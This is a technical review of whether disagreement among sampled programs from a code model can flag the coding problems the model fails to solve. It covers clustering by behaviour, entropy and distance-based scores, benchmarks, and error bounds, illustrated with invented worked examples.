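# Does uncertainty from sampled programs separate the coding problems a model can solve from those it cannot?

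## What is being asked, and why would anyone need to ask it?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Given the same problem twice, it will often produce two different programs. Researchers use this variation as a sign of the model's uncertainty. They draw several programs for one problem, check how far the programs disagree, and reduce the disagreement to a single uncertainty score, which can be computed without knowing the right answer. Researchers have yet to show whether such a score separates the problems a given model can solve from those it cannot.

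The model is given a written description of a task, usually with a function signature or an input format and often with a few worked examples. It writes its program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It samples each token, meaning it picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated runs give different programs. Temperature controls how random the pick is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. A test suite then runs each program on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. These tests are called hidden tests because the problem statement doesn't show them, unlike the public examples. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its sampled programs that pass the hidden tests.

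Pass rates differ widely between problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and showed three problems on which a single sample from it passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest is to write one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string. A developer who receives one program from the model cannot tell directly how likely the model was to solve that problem.

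Temperature matters for any uncertainty measure based on disagreement between samples, because identical samples show no disagreement. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for solving a problem with a single sample and 0.8 for solving it with at least one of 100 samples, probably because samples at the higher temperature were more varied. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, likewise found their uncertainty scores more informative at 0.8 than at 0.2.

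Benchmarks use a test suite to decide whether a program is correct, but in everyday use there is often no suite. Someone using autocomplete in an editor, for example, wants one suggestion and has written no tests for it. Software engineers call whatever decides that a program is correct an oracle, which is usually a test suite with expected outputs or a reference solution. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that oracles are often missing and that existing ones may cover only part of a program's behaviour. Generating more test inputs is easy, but finding the right output for each is hard because it more or less requires having solved the problem already.

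The gap matters most where nobody reads the code before it runs. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of autonomous coding agents and of systems that turn questions into database queries and run them directly, where a wrong program can fail without any visible error. Even an imperfect warning computed from the samples alone would be useful there.

Sharma and David give a small example of what the sign might look like. Each passenger on a list has a 15-character record, with the age in the 12th and 13th characters, and the program must count the passengers over 60. Three programs from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct all read the correct two characters and give the right answer, and they differ only in how they are written. Three programs from CodeGen-6B-mono, an open model from Salesforce, each read different wrong characters. The probabilities that the models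 gave their own programs did not help, because the program with the highest log-probability of the six was wrong. The example compares two models on one problem, whereas a test of an uncertainty score compares one model's results across problems.

### Discrimination, calibration and selection

An uncertainty score discriminates between solvable and unsolvable problems if it tends to be higher for the problems the model fails to solve. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which many papers write as AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsolved problem has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen solved one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change it.

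Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a tool assigns an 80% chance of passing to each program in a large batch, about 80% of them should pass. But if a model solves 60% of a benchmark and the tool assigns 60% to every problem, the tool is perfectly calibrated and still cannot help identify the failures. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found something close to this with four open code models in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Rescaling the models' confidence after the fact brought it much closer to the observed pass rates, but the rescaled numbers predicted little beyond the benchmark's overall pass rate. Many disagreement scores are not probabilities, so they must be converted into probabilities before their calibration can be assessed.

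Selection means choosing which sample to hand over, so it compares programs for the same problem. Results from Chen and colleagues show how much this differs from discrimination. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of their problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average token log-probability raised this to 44.5%, and using the tests to choose raised it to 77.5%. Better selection could close the gap between 44.5% and 77.5%. It could not help with the remaining 22.5% of problems, where no sample passed and the user would need a warning about the whole batch.

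Rathnasuriya and Yang separate a model's ability to write programs that pass from its ability to tell passing programs from failing ones. The standard measure of the first ability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes. Either ability can improve without the other. In their experiments, instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, could make a model more certain about failing programs without consistently improving its ability to tell them from passing ones.

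### The held-out oracle

Computing an AUC requires labelling each problem as solved or unsolved, which can't be done from the sampled programs alone. He and colleagues describe two contest problems for which they drew ten programs each, and both times the programs split eight to two by behaviour. The first problem asks for the sum of a list after replacing every digit of each number with that number's largest digit, and the eight programs that agreed were correct. The second asks for a simulation of pouring water between a glass and a mug, and all ten programs were wrong, eight of them in the same way. A score based only on this split would be the same for both problems, so tests are needed to tell which one the model solved.

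The evaluation needs a held-out oracle to grade the programs, but the uncertainty score must be computed without it. If the score used the expected outputs, a high AUC would be unsurprising and would not show how well the score works in deployment, where those outputs do not exist.

Computing the score may still involve running the programs on probe inputs, which have no expected outputs, and comparing the programs with one another. Sharma and David give the model the problem description and use a separate procedure to look for differences in behaviour between its programs. They use the benchmark's tests only to measure correctness, and they check the score against that measurement.

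The labels also depend on the rule for calling a problem solved. *Code-MUE* (2026), which proposes a score based on a graph of how sampled programs behave, counts a problem as solved if at least one sample passes all tests, whereas He et al. check only the first sample. The same model can therefore have quite different sets of "unsolved" problems in two studies.

### The benchmarks

A few collections of problems recur throughout this work. The oldest is HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex. It has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) as 974 short Python tasks for beginners with three tests each.

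Three tests are too few to catch every wrong program. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates many extra test inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. MBPP+ later added tests to MBPP in the same way. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports that the EvalPlus versions average 784 tests per problem for HumanEval and 105 for MBPP+, which has 378 problems. Weak tests can distort a study of uncertainty because a wrong program that passes can put its problem in the solved group, which makes a score that correctly flagged the problem look mistaken.

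Two AUCs reported on MBPP may be based on different problems as well as different tests. He et al. use 257 MBPP problems, and Bouchard et al. use 386 that others had translated into Java.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records each problem's release date, so researchers can limit testing to problems published after a model's training data ends. Several models did markedly worse on these newer problems, which suggests they had seen some of the older ones. The collection began with 511 problems and about 17 tests per problem, and the version used in most 2026 studies has 1,055 problems. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests but LeetCode does not, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs for the LeetCode problems.

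They also left out problems that accept more than one correct answer. They did this for grading reasons, but it also suits disagreement scores well, since two correct programs should then agree on every valid input. By contrast, He and colleagues note that the tasks in BigCodeBench, 1,140 Python problems that together use 139 software libraries, often allow a range of valid outputs. Two correct programs can differ there, and a naive comparison would count the difference as uncertainty.

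A benchmark also has to suit the model, because the test needs a reasonable number of both solved and unsolved problems. Rathnasuriya and Yang excluded BigCodeBench from their AUC comparison because two of their four models solved fewer than one task in ten. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, solved 95% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems in He and colleagues' experiments, which left very few failures to detect. Older and easier benchmarks become less useful for this test as models improve.

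### From agreeing answers to agreeing programs

The idea of judging correctness by agreement between samples came from language tasks. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each question and selected the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Besides using agreement to select answers, they found that the share of samples agreeing with the selected answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested that low agreement could be a sign that the model's answer is unreliable.

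Counting votes works when the answers are short and come from a fixed set, but in free text the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) therefore groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring how widely the probability is spread, a measure called semantic entropy. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94, which suggests a lot of doubt. If the first two count as one answer, the entropy falls to 0.33.

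Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. They aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with the random seed. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time will show low entropy, so the method is not meant to catch that kind of error.

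The method's weak point is deciding which answers mean the same thing. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post from the Oxford group behind the method, describes a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent although the question turned on the difference. The system also separated an answer giving a full date from one giving only the year, when both were probably fine.

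Programs offer a way around much of this because we can run them. Sharma and David applied semantic entropy to code in 2025, and believed they were the first to do so. They compared programs by symbolic execution, which traces what a program does using symbols in place of actual input values. Later that year, in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues compared programs more directly, by running them on generated inputs and checking whether the outputs matched. If a problem has a single right output for each input, two programs that give different outputs on the same input cannot both be correct, and we can see this without having to interpret a sentence.

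Tools built for natural language transfer poorly to code. Bouchard and colleagues found that classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another could not tell functionally different programs apart and put most of them in a single group. They instead ask a language model whether two programs would behave identically. This method still depends on a model's judgement, though they report that its answers had 93–97% precision when checked against execution.

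Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the model to state it in words or by using its token probabilities. Studies of disagreement scores use both methods mainly as baselines.

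## How is an uncertainty score computed from sampled programs?

Most methods that run the sampled programs group them by behaviour and compute a single number from the groups. The methods differ mainly in how they compute that number and how they treat programs that crash, and both choices can change which problems look uncertain.

### From samples to behaviour clusters

The first step is to draw K programs from the same prompt. Papers by He and colleagues and by Valentin and colleagues draw ten at a temperature of 0.6, while *Code-MUE* draws 100 at a temperature of 1. Bouchard and colleagues draw ten at a temperature of 1, then generate one more by always picking the most likely token. This extra program represents the answer a user would receive.

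The programs then need probe inputs to run on. These usually come from fuzzing, in which software randomly alters seed inputs. The fuzzer that Valentin and colleagues use alters each input without changing its type, by adding 1 or 10 to a number, deleting a character from a string, or swapping two elements of a list. Seeds often come from the benchmark's own tests, so the score may not be independent of those tests. *Code-MUE* builds half of its 20 probe inputs from values that tend to break programs, such as zero, −1 and the empty list, and uses a language model to write typical inputs for the other half.

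Next, every program runs on every input under a time limit, so ten programs and ten inputs make 100 runs. Each run ends in an output value, a specific type of error, or a timeout. A program's record is the list of its outcomes, and programs with identical records form a behaviour cluster. For example, if three programs run on three inputs and their records are (2, 0, 5), (2, 0, 5) and (2, IndexError, 5), the first two share a cluster and the third forms its own.

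Programs in the same cluster gave the same outputs on the inputs tested, but they may differ on others. Adding an input can split a cluster but never merge two, so using too few inputs, or inputs that don't reveal differences between programs, makes a model look more certain than it is.

### Scores that use only the cluster sizes

This example uses eight invented problems with ten sampled programs each. The letter c marks the cluster that passes the hidden tests. The scores use only the cluster sizes, and the c label and the pass rate come from grading afterwards.

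| Problem | Cluster sizes | Pass rate | Cluster count | Disagreement rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10c | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9c, 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| C | 7c, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| D | 4c, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| E | 5, 2, 1c, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| F | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 8, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| H | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.70 |

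The simplest score is the number of clusters, M. It doesn't depend on how the samples are divided among the clusters, so B and G both score 2 even though their samples are divided differently.

The other two scores use the share of samples in each cluster, written pᵢ for cluster i:

Disagreement rate = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For problem C, the disagreement rate is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. If we pick one of the ten programs at random, put it back and pick again, there is a 46% chance that the two picks behave differently. Not putting the first program back would multiply every rate in the table by 10/9 and leave the order of the problems unchanged.

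The two formulas rank D and E in opposite orders. D is slightly more uncertain by disagreement rate (0.70 against 0.68), but E is more uncertain by entropy (1.36 against 1.28), because entropy gives more weight to rare behaviours. The disagreement rate equals Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so each sample contributes 1 − pᵢ, which cannot exceed 1. In the entropy, each sample contributes −ln pᵢ, which keeps growing as its cluster's share shrinks. E has higher entropy because it has three clusters with a single program, while D has only one.

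The difference can be larger than this. Splits of 7-1-1-1 and 6-4 have the same disagreement rate, 0.48, but entropies of 0.94 and 0.67. By entropy, the first is much less certain, even though seven of its programs agree and the other three each behave differently. That order is better if scattered failures are a worse sign than a strong rival answer, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether they are.

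All three scores are the same for A, where every program is right, and F, where every program is wrong in the same way. Any formula that uses only these sizes would also give A and F the same score.

Semantic entropy for ordinary text usually weights each answer by the probability the model gives it, instead of counting samples equally. This is hard to do for programs because the probability of a whole program is the product of its token probabilities, and the programs in Sharma and David's experiments run to about 200 tokens. For one CodeGen program in their passenger example, the logarithm of that product is about −850, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds such a small probability to zero. Sharma and David tried two alternatives: dividing the log-probability by the program's length, and giving every sample the same weight. The two worked about equally well.

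Their passenger example also shows how the weights can mislead. The three CodeGen programs all behave differently, but after normalisation their probabilities are 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The standard entropy formula gives 0.005, which is close to complete certainty, while equal weights give 1.10, the maximum for three samples. (The formula that Sharma and David print leaves out the factor pᵢ before the logarithm, and would give about 17.)

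### Scores that measure how far programs differ

The scores above treat any two clusters as equally different. But two programs may differ on one input in ten or on all ten. He and colleagues therefore define a distance dᵢⱼ between clusters i and j, which is the share of probe inputs on which their outcomes differ, with a discount when both programs crash. Their first score, Semantic Distance Entropy, weights each pair of clusters by that distance:

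SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over each pair of clusters once

Despite the name it contains no logarithm. If every pair of clusters disagreed on every input, SDE would be exactly half the disagreement rate.

The second score, Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy, compares everything with the program the user would actually get. If c* is the cluster of that first program,

DSDE = Σ pᵢ d꜀*ᵢ, summed over all the other clusters

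In two contest problems from He and colleagues, the sampled programs split eight to two, but the distance between the clusters differs. In the digit problem, which the model solved, the two minority programs crash on negative numbers and otherwise agree with the rest. The distance is 0.10, so SDE is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016. In the glass-and-mug problem, which the model failed, the clusters disagree on every input, so the distance is 1 and SDE is 0.16. DSDE is 0.02 for the digit problem and 0.80 for the glass-and-mug problem. Distance explains only part of that forty-fold gap. The rest arises because the first program in the glass-and-mug problem belonged to the smaller cluster, so 80% of the samples counted against it.

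This dependence on the first program can help or hurt. If all of problem E's clusters disagree on every input, DSDE is 0.5 when the first program comes from the cluster of five incorrect programs and 0.9 when it is the single correct program. On DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open code model, SDE had a slightly higher AUC than DSDE (0.778 against 0.769), and He and colleagues suggest that the first sample was less representative for this model.

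Distance also suits some definitions of success better than others. In a second pair of problems, both with a six-to-four split, the distances were 0.30 and 1.00. The first program passed two thirds of the tests on the problem with the lower distance and none on the other, so the lower distance went with the better program. But both programs failed under a strict rule that requires passing every test. Distance weighting makes failures harder to spot when a program is wrong only on a rare case.

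Valentin and colleagues start from a definition in terms of probability. Incoherence is the chance that two independently sampled programs, P₁ and P₂, give different outputs on a random input X:

Incoherence = Pr[P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)]

The measure that DiffTrust estimates comes with a proof relating it to the model's error rate. DiffTrust generates 1,000 inputs, picks two of the ten programs at random for each input, and counts how often their outputs differ. Like SDE, the measure stays low when programs differ only on rare inputs. If we count crashes like any other output, the expected value of the DiffTrust estimate is exactly twice the SDE for the same programs and inputs. The formulas alone therefore can't explain why He and colleagues found SDE so much more informative.

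*Code-MUE* keeps more of the pattern of agreement. For N programs it builds an N × N table W, in which each entry is the share of probe inputs on which two programs agree, and divides the table by N. It then computes the eigenvalues λₖ, a set of numbers that add up to 1 and summarise how the table breaks into groups. The score is their entropy, which physicists call von Neumann entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

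U = −(Σ λₖ ln λₖ) / ln N

When programs from different clusters never agree on any input, the eigenvalues are the cluster shares and some zeros, and the formula gives ordinary semantic entropy divided by ln N. Partial agreement between clusters lowers U. For an eight-to-two split of ten programs, U is 0.22 if the clusters disagree on every input and 0.06 if they disagree on one in ten. U therefore rises with small scattered groups, as entropy does, and with distance, as SDE does. The paper argues for using eigenvalues because average agreement can be the same for one large group with a few outliers and for several groups of similar size.

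### Errors and timeouts

He and colleagues found that 20% to 27% of runs crashed in their LiveCodeBench experiments, depending on the model. They score a difference between two programs as 1 when only one crashes, 0.8 when both crash with different errors, and 0.6 when both crash with the same error. However, programs whose records match completely, including crashes, share a cluster and have distance 0.

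This makes the distance jump. If two programs crash with the same error on five of ten inputs and agree on the other five, their distance is 0. If they then disagree on one of those other five, the distance rises to 0.4 rather than 0.1, because the five shared crashes now count for 0.6 each. The exact penalties seem to matter little in practice, since fitting them separately for each model changed the AUC by at most about 0.01.

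*Code-MUE* counts two runs as agreeing if they raise the same type of error, but not if both time out, since one program may be stuck in an infinite loop and the other merely slow. It counts a program with a syntax error as disagreeing with every other program. Sharma and David likewise put each invalid program in its own cluster. Valentin and colleagues set a 60-second limit but give no rule for comparing crashes.

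These rules can produce opposite scores from the same programs. Suppose all ten programs time out on every input. Under the *Code-MUE* rule, no two programs agree, so the score is 1, the maximum. If He and colleagues treat a timeout as another type of error, as they seem to, all ten records match and the score is 0. The *Code-MUE* paper describes a milder case in which a model had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The model kept writing a loop over every n-digit number, which is logically correct but far too slow for large n, so the problem received a high uncertainty score.

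Isolating broken programs makes the score depend partly on correctness. That is fair, because a program with a syntax error is wrong whatever the expected output is. But a high score may then mean that the model consistently writes broken or slow code, rather than that it is unsure between answers.

DSDE's AUC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.819 with a time limit of 0.1 seconds, 0.844 with 0.2 and 0.821 with 0.3. DSDE is therefore robust to the time limit, according to He and colleagues, who report that under 2% of problems had any timeout at each setting. So few timeouts should hardly change the AUC, which suggests that something else varied between the runs.

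### Other ways to decide that two programs are equivalent

Different outputs for the same input are firm evidence that two programs differ. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that they are equivalent, because the programs may differ on an untested input. Comparing outputs also requires a safe place to run unknown code, and tasks where correct programs give identical outputs. Correct programs for BigCodeBench tasks often give different outputs, so He and colleagues grouped programs by which conditions from the task description their outputs satisfied, which moves the score closer to checking correctness.

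Sharma and David use symbolic execution, which follows each path through a program and records the conditions for taking it and the resulting value of each variable. It then looks for an input on which two programs would behave differently. In the passenger problem, a program that tests for "60 or over" instead of "over 60" is wrong only when somebody is exactly 60. Random inputs could easily miss that case, but symbolic execution can solve for it. No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, so Sharma and David explore paths only up to a fixed depth. *Code-MUE* describes such methods as often too slow or too tied to one language for general use.

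When Bouchard and colleagues use a language model to judge equivalence, the first program starts a cluster. Each later program joins the first cluster whose representative the judge labels equivalent, or starts a new one. This works where running the code is impractical, for example when it needs a private database. The judge more often erred by separating programs that behaved the same than by grouping programs that behaved differently. Among Python programs grouped by matching test outputs, it put 10% to 18% outside their group's main cluster. For SQL database queries, it put 42% to 45% outside, but this is an upper bound because the researchers could compare only whether the queries passed. Such splits make the model that wrote the programs look less certain than it is. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the AUC by up to about 0.07.

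Comparing the text of the programs takes less computation. CodeBLEU, a common measure, combines overlapping sequences of tokens with similarities in syntax and in the flow of data between variables. Another approach converts each program into a vector with an embedding model and measures the angle between vectors. In an example from the *Code-MUE* paper, a function that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest may differ by a single character, > or <, so both kinds of measure score them as nearly identical. Both can also give a low similarity score to two correct programs that use different algorithms.

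Natural-language entailment, which groups two answers if each follows from the other, does worst at forming clusters. The sentence classifier that Bouchard and colleagues tried put all eleven programs in a single cluster for over 80% of the Python and SQL problems. The likely reason is that programs for one problem share most of their names, structure and vocabulary, and the classifier, which was trained on what sentences imply, doesn't detect when a small edit such as a changed comparison sign makes the code behave differently.

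With a single cluster, the entropy is zero whether the programs are right or wrong, so every row in the table above would look like A and F. The AUC for Python was therefore between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models. The classifier's raw probability that two programs do not contradict each other reached an AUC of about 0.70, so some information was present before the clustering. The classifier also did comparatively well on SQL, whose queries read more like English.

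### Four design choices

He and colleagues sort the existing scores by four choices:

- **Equivalence:** how the method decides whether two programs behave alike.
- **Aggregation:** whether it uses only the cluster shares ("marginal") or compares clusters in pairs.
- **Reference:** for pairwise scores, whether it compares all pairs or only the top program with the alternatives. Some methods of the second kind also ignore how common each alternative is.
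- **Dissimilarity:** whether two behaviours simply match or not, or can differ by degrees.

Under this scheme, semantic entropy is marginal. SDE makes graded comparisons between all pairs of programs, and DSDE makes them between the top program and its alternatives. The scheme is useful because two scores with similar names can differ in several of these choices at once, so a gap between their AUCs doesn't show which choice caused it.

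The categories overlap. The disagreement rate is a yes-or-no comparison over all pairs, but it can also be computed from the shares alone, so it fits both kinds of aggregation. He and colleagues list DiffTrust as a yes-or-no score anchored to the top program, which seems inconsistent with the definition that Valentin and colleagues give. That definition uses two randomly chosen programs and averages over inputs, so DiffTrust measures degrees of difference over all pairs, as SDE does.

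### How many programs and inputs, and at what temperature?

More samples mainly help reveal rare behaviours. Suppose a model writes a different program one time in ten, as in problem B. Three samples will all agree 73% of the time, which makes the problem look like A. With ten samples this happens 35% of the time, and with 50 almost never.

For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues report that DSDE had an AUC of 0.783 with three programs and three inputs, and 0.844 with ten of each. The smaller setup kept 82% of the larger one's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. This is a fairer figure than the roughly 93% they report, which is the ratio of the two AUCs. The smaller setup took about 2 seconds per problem instead of 5.7. Using up to 20 programs or up to 1,000 inputs brought no clear further gain, but they tested this on only 50 problems, too few to rule out a modest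 improvement.

Two other studies used larger numbers of programs. Valentin and colleagues measured DiffTrust's detection rate for GPT-4o, which is the share of problems with at least one observed error where the tool also found at least one disagreement. *Code-MUE* reports the AUC of its score.

| Programs per problem | DiffTrust detection rate, MBPP | DiffTrust detection rate, HumanEval | *Code-MUE* AUC |
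|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | – |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 0.635 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | – |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | 0.765 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | 0.776 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.782 |

Both show diminishing returns, but starting at different sample counts. Bouchard and colleagues found that five samples came within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUC for ten in most settings, whereas the detection rate in *Code-MUE* rose by 0.13 between five and 25 samples. This may be partly because *Code-MUE* counts a problem as solved if even one of 100 programs passes, and five samples provide little information about such a rare success. The detection rate also differs from an AUC, which measures how often the tool ranks one problem correctly against another, because it records only whether there was any disagreement.

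Extra inputs usually help less than extra programs, but they add little time. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised DiffTrust's detection rate on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. For *Code-MUE*, going from four inputs to 20 strengthened the rank correlation with correctness from −0.68 to −0.83. With 100 programs and 20 inputs, generating the programs took 51.5 of the 55.4 seconds per problem, and running them took less than a tenth of a second.

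Higher temperatures also help, at least over the range researchers have tried. DSDE's AUC rose from 0.779 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.844 at 0.6 and 0.853 at 0.8. DiffTrust's detection rate on MBPP rose from 54% at 0.2 to 81% at 1.0. But temperature also changes which programs are correct, and therefore which problems count as solved. The rise in AUC may partly reflect that change.

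## Why should disagreement reveal failure, and which failures can it not reveal?

When each input to a problem has only one right output, disagreement between programs proves that the model makes mistakes on that problem. Programs can also share a mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are correct.

### A bound on the error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the published version of the paper behind DiffTrust, turn the first half of this into an inequality. They define the error on a problem as the probability that a randomly sampled program P gives the wrong output on a random input X. If f is the correct function,

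Error = Pr[P(X) ≠ f(X)]

Incoherence, the chance that two sampled programs P₁ and P₂ disagree on X, is at most twice that:

Incoherence ≤ 2 × Error

If P₁(X) and P₂(X) differ, at least one of them differs from f(X). So the probability of a disagreement is at most the probability that at least one program is wrong, which is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model and prompt, so each is wrong with probability equal to the error. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most twice the error.

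The same argument works for whole programs. If two programs fall in different behaviour clusters, at least one of them is wrong on some probe input, so the disagreement rate is at most twice the share of wrong programs. In the eight-problem example, problem C has a disagreement rate of 0.46, so at least 23% of its programs are wrong. The actual share is 30%. For problem B, the bound is 9% and the actual share is 10%.

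The bound is weaker for problems with more errors. Incoherence cannot exceed 1, so the inequality can never prove that more than half of the programs are wrong. We can get a stronger bound because correct programs always agree with one another. If a share q of the programs is correct, two random draws agree at least q² of the time. The disagreement rate is then at most 1 − q², so q is at most √(1 − disagreement rate). For Problem H, which has the highest disagreement rate in the example (0.80), the original inequality proves that at least 40% of the programs are wrong, and the stronger bound raises this to 55%. All of them are in fact wrong, but disagreement alone cannot establish that.

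Both bounds give only a minimum for the error, so the error can be high even when disagreement is low. Problem F, for example, has a disagreement rate of zero and an error of 1.

### What the sampling guarantees

Incoherence has to be estimated from repeated draws, each with two new programs and a new input. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the number of draws needed. For the estimate to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

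N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 738 draws. The main text of the 2025 preprint by Valentin and colleagues omits ε² by mistake, so the misprinted formula gives two draws for δ = 0.05 however precise the estimate must be. The preprint's appendix and the 2026 version have the correct formula.

Finding out whether there is any disagreement at all takes fewer draws. If the incoherence is at least ε, each draw misses it with probability at most 1 − ε, and N draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ gives

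N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = δ = 0.05, the answer is 58.4, so 59 draws are enough. If all 59 agree, we can rule out an incoherence of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

Valentin and colleagues go too far when they describe this as a way to certify that a model generates correct programs for a task, because low incoherence puts no upper limit on the error. On problem F, where the model always makes the same mistake, all the sampled programs would agree, however many we drew.

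The guarantee also requires two new programs for each draw, so 59 draws need 118 programs. To save money, DiffTrust reuses the same ten programs for all 1,000 inputs. This tests those ten thoroughly but reveals little about the other programs the model might have written. Suppose the model writes an alternative program one time in ten, and the alternative differs from the usual program on every input. The incoherence is 0.18, and 59 draws with new programs would almost certainly reveal it. But 35% of the time, all ten fixed programs will be the usual one, and testing more inputs will not reveal any disagreement. Ten programs make only five independent pairs, and if all five agree, we can rule out only an incoherence above 0.45 at the same level of confidence.

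### What "no false positives" means

Valentin and colleagues write that a detector based on incoherence "never produces false positives". By a false positive they mean disagreement on a problem where the error is zero, and the inequality does rule that out. But a nonzero error doesn't mean the model can't solve the problem. The sampled programs disagree on Problem B, which the model solves nine times in ten.

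Suppose we flag the problems in the example that show any disagreement, which are B, C, D, E, G and H. All six have at least one wrong program, so there are no false positives as Valentin and colleagues define them, and the only problem with errors that we miss is F. But if we count a problem as solved when at least one of its ten programs passes, the model has solved B, C, D and E. Four of the six flags are then false alarms, and we catch two of the three unsolved problems.

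The guarantee also requires each input to have exactly one right output. It fails for tasks that allow several valid outputs, and for inputs with no defined answer, which a fuzzer can easily produce. Rounding can also make equivalent methods disagree. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes two mathematically equivalent ways of testing an angle that give different answers in borderline cases, because the specification compares numbers with a tolerance.

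### When wrong programs agree

How well disagreement tracks failure depends on how the wrong programs behave. Suppose a share q of the programs is correct and all the wrong ones behave identically. There are two clusters, with shares q and 1 − q, so the disagreement rate is

1 − q² − (1 − q)² = 2q(1 − q)

The score is 0.18 both when q is 0.1 and when q is 0.9, so it can't be used to distinguish a problem the model nearly always gets wrong from one it nearly always gets right.

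At the other extreme, every wrong program behaves differently, so each wrong behaviour has a negligible share and the disagreement rate is about 1 − q². This gives 0.99 when q is 0.1 and 0.19 when q is 0.9, which clearly separates the two problems.

Real problems lie between these extremes. If two random wrong programs agree with probability a, the disagreement rate is 1 − q² − a(1 − q)².

| Share of correct programs, q | Wrong programs all agree (a = 1) | Wrong programs agree a quarter of the time (a = 0.25) | Wrong programs all differ (a = 0) |
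|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the wrong programs all differ, disagreement falls steadily as the share of correct programs, q, increases, as a good score should. If some wrong programs agree, disagreement rises with q at first and falls only after q passes a/(1 + a), where a is the probability that two wrong programs agree. That point is 0.5 if the wrong programs all agree and 0.2 if they agree a quarter of the time.

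On a problem the model never solves, the disagreement rate is 1 − a, so it measures only how much the wrong programs differ from one another. Problems F, G and H all have a pass rate of zero, but a is 1 for F, 0.68 for G and 0.20 for H. Only H has a higher disagreement rate than every problem the model solves at least once.

Disagreement is especially difficult to use for detecting failure on tasks with yes-or-no answers, because each input has only one wrong answer and any two programs that are wrong on it must agree. If a share e of the programs is wrong on an input, the chance that two sampled programs disagree there is exactly 2e(1 − e), as in the worst case above. Two wrong programs can disagree with each other only if they fail on different inputs.

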